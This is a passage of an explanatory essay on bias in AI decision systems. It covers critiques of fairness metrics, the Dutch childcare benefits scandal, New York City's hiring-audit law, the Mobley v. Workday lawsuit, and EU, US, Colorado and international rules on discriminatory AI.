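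Research on language models has a similar weakness. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and Daumé III (2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that the papers' motives were often vague and their methods poorly matched to those motives. They ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, to whom, in what way and why. It would be hard to meet that standard with counts of reasoning tokens, for example.

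*Where fairness fails* (Hoffmann, 2019) traces the limits of fairness research to American discrimination law. That law centres on finding a culprit, such as a prejudiced manager, and fairness research puts "bad data" or a "bad algorithm" in the same role. Both focus on people who are disadvantaged and pay little attention to how others gain their advantages. Both also concentrate on rights, opportunities and money, which leaves out harms such as Google's insulting search results for "black girls".

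Hoffmann also points out that equal false positive rates can have unequal effects, because people with more time and money are better able to contest a mistake. In numbers:

**lasting error rate = false positive rate × (1 − share of errors corrected)**

Suppose a benefits office uses software that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claimants in both a rich and a poor district. If 80 per cent of those wrongly flagged in the rich district get the decision reversed, and 20 per cent in the poor one do, the lasting error rates are 1 and 4 per cent, a difference that testing the software alone would not reveal.

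The philosopher Youjin Kong took the case against subgroups furthest in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), which describes a dilemma. If developers protect every combination of attributes, the groups shrink until only individuals are left. Thirty yes-or-no attributes make more than a billion groups, which would average about eight people each if the data covered everyone on Earth. If developers stop earlier, they have to choose which groups count. Several methods protect only groups large enough to measure, but a group may be small because of discrimination.

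Some groups do not appear in the data. At American airports, officers operating body scanners had to select male or female for each passenger. The researcher Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and transgender, describes setting off an alarm whichever option the officer chose. Nobody could calculate the false alarm rate for nonbinary passengers from records that allow only two sexes.

Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. Suppose 30 white men and three Black women apply to a philosophy department, and it admits a third of each group. It admits ten white men and one Black woman, in a field that already has very few Black women. Kong thinks the department may need to admit two or all three of the women. Kong calls the repair of a biased algorithm *weak fairness*, and the use of algorithms to make society fairer *strong fairness*.

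Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that fairness is a property of the whole institution that makes a decision, and that looking for it in the software alone is a mistake. Even if COMPAS had no racial gap, people could still ask whether a state should jail anyone for a crime they have not yet committed.

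Hiring software has the same problem. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind a job applicant in a video, one product gave the applicant a much higher score. The product could pass a bias audit as long as bookshelves helped every group equally. Narayanan adds that employers mostly use such tools for low-paid jobs. The indignity therefore falls mainly on poorer people, and comparing applicants within one system does not reveal this.

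### Participation, reparation and refusal

The mildest proposal is to involve the people a system affects. Kong proposes that the designers of a risk score talk to defendants, prisoners, social workers and judges before they build it. D'Ignazio, Harini Suresh and colleagues have tried something similar with activists who record killings of women. Together they built software to find news reports of these killings and debated which deaths it should include. Participation was fairly easy there because the users wanted the tool. Defendants have no such interest in a risk score, and a company can consult people and then ignore them. OpenAI, for example, surveyed the public about its Model Spec, then decided for itself which of the resulting proposals to adopt.

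In *Algorithmic reparation* (2021), Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang go further, proposing that developers design systems to undo past harm instead of trying to treat everyone alike in a society that does not. Kong's admissions example would be one application. Davis and colleagues also accept that the right step may be to remove a system or never build it.

The case for refusing to build is strongest for surveillance. Hoffmann (2020), in *Terms of inclusion*, warns that bringing more people into data systems does not remove the dangers of pervasive data collection. A face search that recognised Black women as reliably as white men would produce fewer false matches, but it would also make Black women easier to track. IBM, whose software *Gender Shades* had tested, announced in 2020 that it no longer sold general-purpose face recognition, and objected to its use for mass surveillance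 and racial profiling. *The Verge* reported in 2023 that IBM had signed a contract with the British government for a biometric system that included face matching. One company's refusal also leaves the market to others, so it protects people only if many companies join in or a government requires it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of about 583,000 households. During the 2010s the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded large sums back. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The critics' questions can be applied to this case using official documents.

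From April 2013 to November 2019, the authority's benefits office used software trained on past applications to identify new ones likely to contain mistakes. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister, explains that the software scored applications and changes from 0 to 1 each month. The average score was 0.05. Officials then checked as many of the highest-scoring cases as they had staff for.

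Politicians and senior officials set the goal. According to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), political choices had pushed the benefits office towards fighting fraud since 2011. The pressure grew after a gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to claim benefits in their names. However, the software predicted mistakes of any kind, so its score could not distinguish a confused parent from a dishonest one. Part of its official purpose was to spare parents large repayments by catching mistakes early.

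According to the ministry's letter, five groups were over-represented among the software's 1,000 highest scores for childcare benefit: people without Dutch nationality, people without a partner, families with an income below €20,000, city-dwellers, and parents who used many hours of childcare. The finding about people without a partner does not distinguish mothers from fathers, although accounts of the affair often mention single mothers. Most single parents in the Netherlands are women, so mothers probably made up most of this group.

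The software used nationality directly. Not being Dutch raised an applicant's score, while people with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged both this practice and the office's use of nationality in its search for organised fraud to be unlawful and discriminatory.

The ministry attributes some of the over-representation to people on low incomes receiving the largest benefits, but it could not rule out bias. The figures are not error rates, so they do not show whether the software was wrong more often about foreigners. They also do not show whether foreign single parents fared worse than either trait alone would suggest, because they list each trait separately.

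Parents bore the consequences of errors. New applicants sometimes waited months for their money, and under the strict rules a small mistake could lead to a large repayment. Poorer families also had more to repay. Suppose one family earns €18,000 and has received €12,000 in benefits, while another earns €90,000 and has received €4,000. If both have to repay everything, the first owes two thirds of a year's income and the second about 4 per cent. This difference would remain even if the software flagged both kinds of family equally often.

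In principle any parent could contest the outcome, but the process made this difficult. The officials who checked a case knew neither its score nor why the software had selected it. This may have kept the score from prejudicing them, but it also left them unable to explain the selection to a parent. If the office failed to record a parent's documents properly, it could wrongly cut the benefit. The country's highest administrative court upheld the strict repayment rules until October 2019.

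Even the regulator had trouble getting reliable answers from the tax authority. In 2017 the authority told it that nationality played no part in selecting applicants for extra checks. Two years later the director of the benefits office admitted that the authority's answers had been incorrect or incomplete.

Equal error rates would not have changed the repayment rules, found the lost documents or stopped the separate team that investigated suspected organised fraud. Narayanan classes the affair mainly as a failure of procedural protections, such as the right to an explanation and an appeal. The regulator's findings suggest that it was also a case of discrimination.

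Better measurement would still have helped. The Ministerie van Financiën admits that staff reviewed the software's technical performance but did not properly consider its purpose or its results as a whole until late 2019. A count of the highest scores by nationality and income could have alerted staff years earlier. Retraining also removed part of the problem. As the software received more examples of correct applications from people who were not Dutch, nationality became less predictive, and the office dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018.

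### Objections and replies

Some critical claims are hard to refute. Critics can cite software that treats Black women worse than others as evidence of oppression, but if it treats them better, as in several hiring audits, they can still say that the developer has hidden the problem or wants good publicity. Ovalle and colleagues describe intersectionality as an "analytical sensibility", which guides the choice of questions and does not predict results. That is a reasonable defence, but a guide to asking questions cannot be evidence that a particular system oppresses anyone. The evidence has to come from narrower claims that could turn out false, such as the claim that small technical fixes delay deeper reform. Narayanan, who shares many of the critics' concerns, notes that scholars often assert this and that it is hard to test.

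The problem of endless groups also affects intersectionality. If "women" hides the difference between Black and white women, then "Black women" hides the difference between rich and poor ones, and so on. Katherine Gasdaglis and Alex Madva replied in 2020 that intersectionality is an ideal that prompts further research, and that nobody has to complete the list. Kong proposes studying racism and sexism as structures instead of splitting people into ever smaller categories.

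Someone still has to decide which structures matter, but history can guide that decision. Kong imagines hiring software that marks down Asian women, and also Asian American men who went to universities on the West Coast. There is ample evidence that employers have discriminated against Asian women, but little that they have discriminated against people for attending West Coast universities. History is less useful as a guide for groups whose mistreatment nobody has recorded, the groups D'Ignazio and Klein worry about most.

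Designers may reasonably complain that this kind of analysis gives them few rules. Kong offers questions instead of a method, and Ovalle and colleagues repeatedly recommend "vigilance", which is hard to translate into a design specification. The nine AI practitioners interviewed for *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025) agreed that technical corrections were not enough, but many described weak enforcement of ethical standards and inconsistent support from their employers. Nine interviews cannot represent a profession, though the complaint is plausible.

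The Dutch case suggests some rules. An office can record why it selected someone, tell them, limit what it reclaims for an honest mistake, and regularly check who has the highest scores.

Researchers can also turn some moral objections into numbers. Narayanan cites a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a crime or spend some time in jail. If only these two harms count, detention is worthwhile when:

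**chance of the crime × harm of the crime > harm of detention**

If people find a month in jail as bad as being robbed, a court could justify jailing someone for a month to prevent a robbery only if the robbery were practically certain. Stevenson and Mayson found that people dreaded jail so much that no existing risk tool was accurate enough to identify defendants who should be detained. Their result depends on survey answers about hypothetical choices, but it addresses whether detention prevents enough harm to justify the harm it causes, which a comparison of error rates does not.

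Another objection is that critical scholars build contested political views into their premises. Many people think a university should judge each applicant individually, and would call Kong's admissions policy unfair to the white men it turned away. Ovalle and colleagues write that predicting reoffending "only serves to uphold the carceral state". That claim is too sweeping, because in the New York simulation an algorithm could have jailed far fewer defendants without more defendants missing court.

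Critics answer that the alternatives are political too. Narayanan gives the example of where Amazon chose to offer free same-day delivery in 2016. White residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in an area that qualified. Amazon said it had considered only cost and efficiency, but ignoring the effects of segregation is also a choice. This reply shows that both sides have values, but not whose are better. Narayanan thinks that such questions belong in democratic politics, and that the field has mostly avoided trying to persuade the public. People can support some of the critics' demands without sharing their ideology. For example, people who disagree about reparation can agree that the Dutch parents should have had an explanation and a fair appeal.

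Finally, rapid improvement challenges the claim that bias is intrinsic to AI. Microsoft removed most of its errors on darker-skinned women soon after *Gender Shades* was published, and newer tokenizers have greatly reduced the extra cost of processing Hindi and Tamil. These results refute the claim if "intrinsic" means that developers cannot reduce a particular gap, but not the weaker claim that every system contains somebody's choices about what to count and whom to serve.

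Critics can also point out that some of the improvement followed public criticism. Google had changed its results for "black girls" by the time Noble's book came out. In 2018 a historian at a large engineering association tried a search suggested by the book's blurb, got different results and criticised the book on the association's behalf. He later apologised and admitted he had not read it. The new results showed that Google had been able to change what its search returned, but they did not contradict Noble's account of the old results.

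## Law and policy on discriminatory AI

Legislators wrote discrimination law with employers, landlords and lenders in mind, and courts must now apply it to software. Europe has added rules specifically for AI, while the US government has moved to weaken one of the main legal tools against discriminatory software.

### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

The law in most Western countries recognises two kinds of discrimination. The first, called direct discrimination in European law and disparate treatment in American law, occurs when an employer treats someone worse because of their race or sex. The second, called indirect discrimination in Europe and disparate impact in America, occurs when a rule that is the same for everyone puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason.

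The leading American case on unequal effect is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. Far fewer Black than white applicants met these requirements, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it meant to discriminate.

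Showing a gap between groups is therefore only the first step in a claim. The employer can reply that the job requires the practice, but the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally good alternative that would have produced a smaller gap. Seniority systems like the one at General Motors have their own exemption.

American discrimination law distinguishes unequal treatment from unequal effect. A model that gives a résumé a lower score when the name changes treats two people differently, but a claim of unequal treatment generally requires proof of intent, and the software's maker may not have known the model did this. American lawsuits over biased software therefore depend heavily on unequal effect.

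### New York City's audit law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor review their hiring and promotion software every year. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software at least ten business days before using it.

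Suppose equal numbers of four groups apply for a job:

| | Selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black men | 38% | 0.95 |
| Black women | 28% | 0.70 |

The software selects 39 per cent of white applicants and 33 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.85. It also selects 39 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women, which gives the same ratio. Both ratios are above the customary threshold of 0.8. Black women fall well below it, but this is visible only when applicants are grouped by race and gender together. The gap between Black women and white men could be due to chance if there were 100 applicants in each group, but almost certainly not if there were 1,000.

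The city's own made-up example shows the same difficulty with small groups. Its only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for Native American women, of whom the software selected 7 out of 17. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, as Native American women do in this example.

For software that gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a gap among the top candidates, who are often the only ones an employer interviews. If 55 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women score above the median, the ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.82. But if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, the same ratio for scoring in the top 5 per cent is about 0.6.

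An employer can also avoid the law by giving the software slightly less weight. The city's rules cover a score that counts for more than any other factor, or that can overrule the others. For example, they cover a score worth 40 per cent of a decision when two other factors are worth 30 per cent each, but not when all three count equally.

The law does not require an employer to stop using software that fails the 0.8 test, however badly, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The fines of up to $1,500 per violation are for missing audits and notices, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

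### How far employers comply

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the others broke the law, because each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its software.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every public audit up to November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios appeared only when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, so an audit by sex alone would have missed all of them.

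Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance. In 41 per cent of the result sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no such clear pattern.

Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the city does not let auditors guess it. Suppose the software selected 40 of 100 known Black applicants, and another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27 per cent (40 ÷ 150), if the software selected none of the 50, to 60 per cent (90 ÷ 150), if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published ratios and found that, in the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed that the applicants with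 missing data had the same racial and sexual mix as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

A few audits were close to meaningless. One used scores from a random number generator, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) notes that even a sound audit misses a great deal, because software can select every group at the same rate and still judge qualifications inaccurately.

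The city has done little to enforce the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article, reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies. The city had received two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software has assessed them. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which sells the bias audits that the law requires.

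Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and has required them to tell workers when they use AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

### The lawsuit against Workday

The most important American case concerns Workday, whose recruitment software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, according to the plaintiffs. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reports his allegation that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have revealed his race. The plaintiffs also allege that the software learns from employers' existing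 workforces and so repeats their biases. Workday denies this and says its software looks only at qualifications.

Workday did not employ the people its software assessed, so the court had to decide whether they could sue it. Judge Rita Lin found that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not recruit candidates. But she found that it could be an employer's "agent" if its customers had delegated to it the task of advancing and rejecting applicants, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate and allowed the claims that its software had unequal effects to proceed.

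On 22 June 2026 the judge allowed most of an expanded lawsuit against Workday to proceed. She rejected the company's argument that California's discrimination law did not protect people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain her reasoning in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designed and ran the software from its Californian headquarters, so the alleged conduct took place in California wherever the applicants lived. Workday could also be directly liable for its own part in the decisions, whether or not its customers were liable.

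The ruling allowed one plaintiff to proceed with a claim that the software can infer illness from proxies such as gaps in employment and screen people out for it, in breach of disability law. Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it, as Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that applicants can bring unequal-effect claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

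The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger classes. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments. The company says that each customer decides which features to switch on and whom to reject, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants report the same outcomes at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as at nearly 500 that had not.

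That last argument is weaker than it seems, because most job applicants receive a rejection or no reply. A better test would compare the gap between older and younger applicants, or Black and white ones, at the 112 employers with the same gap at the others. The age data needed for this comparison seem to be missing, since Workday says the records its opponents obtained contain none. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

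### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to prevent discrimination before anyone has to sue. It classes a system as *high-risk* if people use it for certain important decisions, including those about hiring, school admissions, credit, public benefits, policing and asylum.

A company that develops a high-risk system must assess its risks, check its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and correct them. It must also document how the system works, keep logs and design it so that a person can oversee it. An employer that uses such a system must assign trained staff to oversee it and tell workers and applicants that it is in use. Public bodies, and companies that score people for credit or for life and health insurance, must assess the effects on people's rights before they use such a system. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask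 for an explanation. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

The Act does not set a numerical threshold like the 0.8 line or require developers to publish results for combined groups. Developers of most high-risk systems, including hiring software, check their own compliance. A company could therefore test by race and by sex separately and conclude that there was no problem, though a regulator might disagree.

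To test for racial bias, developers need to know people's race, which European privacy law treats as sensitive data, along with religion, health and sexual orientation. The Act allows them to use such data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must restrict access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Sex is not on the list of sensitive data, so the law makes it easier to compare women with men than Black women with white women. Even with permission, developers may have no data to use, because many European employers have never recorded their applicants' ethnicity.

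Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An EU amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. The amendment also extended the permission to use sensitive data to AI systems that are not high-risk. Until the high-risk rules apply, people who think hiring software has wronged them have to rely on ordinary discrimination and privacy law.

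### The American orders of 2025

President Trump's administration regards many attempts to correct bias as discriminatory. An April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, told federal agencies to deprioritize enforcing rules against practices with unequal effects. It argues that the law should guarantee equal opportunity, not equal results, and that liability for unequal outcomes between groups creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination. According to the order, employers must then consider race to protect themselves, which it calls unconstitutional.

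The presumption is weaker than that, since employers can defend requirements that a job really needs. But a defence is expensive, and a cautious company might prefer to adjust its numbers.

The EEOC, the federal job discrimination agency, decided to close its remaining investigations based only on unequal effect by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department repealed its own rules against unequal effect in programmes that receive federal money. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote liability for unequal effect into job discrimination law in 1991. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can therefore still sue, though now largely without the agency's help.

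*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, a July 2025 order, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Its examples of failure include a model, evidently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders in pictures. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI, and objects to concepts such as "intersectionality", "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism".

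In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. New contracts must require compliance, and sellers must supply basic documents about their model, its acceptable uses and how users can report bad answers. An agency can cancel the contract of a seller that does not fix a violation. These demands are modest and do not require a company to reveal its training data or the model's internals. The harder problem is who decides what is neutral. A model that explains systemic racism when asked is giving information, but a developer seeking federal contracts may find it safer to train the model to avoid the subject.

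### Colorado's law

Colorado passed the first broad American law on discriminatory AI in 2024. Developers and users of AI for important decisions would have had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful unequal effects. Companies complained about the cost, and the governor, Jared Polis, signed the law with reservations. The legislature then delayed its start from February to June 2026.

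In December 2025 Trump issued another order, which singled out Colorado's law and said it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order also set up a team in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law as a violation of free speech, and the department joined the case on xAI's side. The department objected that the law exempted software used to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which in its view meant the state was forbidding some racial discrimination while permitting other kinds.

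The exemption was the law's weakest point. The claim about false results is less convincing, because the law required reasonable care, not equal results. A company could have met that duty by testing its software and dropping criteria that the job did not need.

Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new version, due to start in January 2027, drops the duty of care. It focuses on telling people about the software, explaining decisions that go against them, and letting them correct their data and ask for a human review. These are close to the protections the Dutch parents lacked, but they help one person at a time. An applicant who gets an explanation still cannot see whether the software rejects Black women more often than anyone else.

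### Does correction remove bias or add it?

If software passes 60 per cent of applicants from group A and 40 per cent from group B, the impact ratio is 0.67. That ratio alone is not enough to judge whether a correction would be fair.

If the software is right about everyone, 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B can do the job. To reach a ratio of 0.8, the employer would have to accept eight unqualified people out of every 100 in group B, or turn away ten qualified people out of every 100 in group A. Those ten would lose a job because of their group, although they had wronged nobody. The Supreme Court sided with people in a similar position in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black ones, and the court ruled that discarding the results was racial discrimination.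 Employers may discard results for this reason only if they have strong evidence that they would otherwise be liable for the exam's unequal effect.

Now suppose that 60 per cent of both groups can do the job, but the software rejects a third of the capable people in group B. It again passes 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. Here the discrimination comes from the uncorrected software, which rejects 20 capable people out of every 100 in group B. The hospital score that predicted spending had this kind of fault, and correcting it did not require giving anyone points for their race.

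People who oppose liability for unequal effect tend to have the first situation in mind, while supporters tend to think of the second. Supporters have a good reply when accused of wanting quotas. A gap between groups only obliges the employer to show that its test measures what the job needs. Without that obligation, few employers would check. Opponents can answer that proving a test valid is slow and expensive, so companies will quietly even out their hiring numbers instead.

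Hiring models may already have overcorrected for bias. Gao and colleagues found that most newer models favoured Black and female names, and concluded that a bias in either direction fails the test of equal treatment. When two résumés differ only in the name, the applicants are equally qualified, so any consistent preference is an error. Both sides should be able to accept a correction that stops names from affecting the result.

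American law allows some corrections for bias and forbids others. Since 1991, employers have not been allowed to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, but they can drop a requirement that the job does not need. Dropping it fixes a faulty test but does not help people who are less qualified because they went to worse schools. Whether an employer should make up for that disadvantage depends on who ought to bear the burden of past injustice, and measuring the software cannot settle that.

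### Gender in international agreements

International bodies have also written principles for AI, most of which are not binding. In *The Gender Code*, Cupać (2025) examined how the main ones cover gender.

| Document | Binding? | Treatment of gender |
|---|---|---|
| OECD recommendation, 2019, amended 2024 | No | One mention, in a list of inequalities to reduce |
| G20 AI principles, 2019 | No | The same mention, copied from the OECD |
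| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | No | A section of its own, on stereotypes, pay gaps and women's part in developing AI |
| G7 Hiroshima principles and code, 2023 | No | None |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes | Several mentions, mostly in the introduction and in provisions on voluntary codes |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Yes, for states that ratify it | A duty to respect equality, "including gender equality" |

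Cupać sees a trend towards more explicit treatment of gender, but the G7 texts, which are newer than UNESCO's, do not mention it. Whether a document addresses gender may depend more on the type of organisation that issued it than on the year. Few of the documents consider how gender combines with race or class, though UNESCO's are the main exception. Cupać regards weak enforcement as a general problem.

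Counting mentions is a limited test, because a general ban on discrimination protects women without naming them. New York's short city law does more to expose what happens to Black women than any document in the table, because it specifies a calculation. Cupać's proposal for compulsory "intersectional impact assessments" would move international rules in that direction, but New York's experience suggests the assessments would achieve little without complete data and an active regulator.

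Rich countries wrote most of these texts. No African country belongs to the G7 or the 38-member OECD, and no African government took part when the Council of Europe negotiated its convention with its 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries had taken part in all of them and 118 in none. Most of the 118 were in the Global South, where companies buy much of their data work.

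UNESCO's recommendation is the clearest exception. A group of 24 experts from all regions drafted it, and it applies to all 194 member states. But it is voluntary, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was not a member when UNESCO adopted it.
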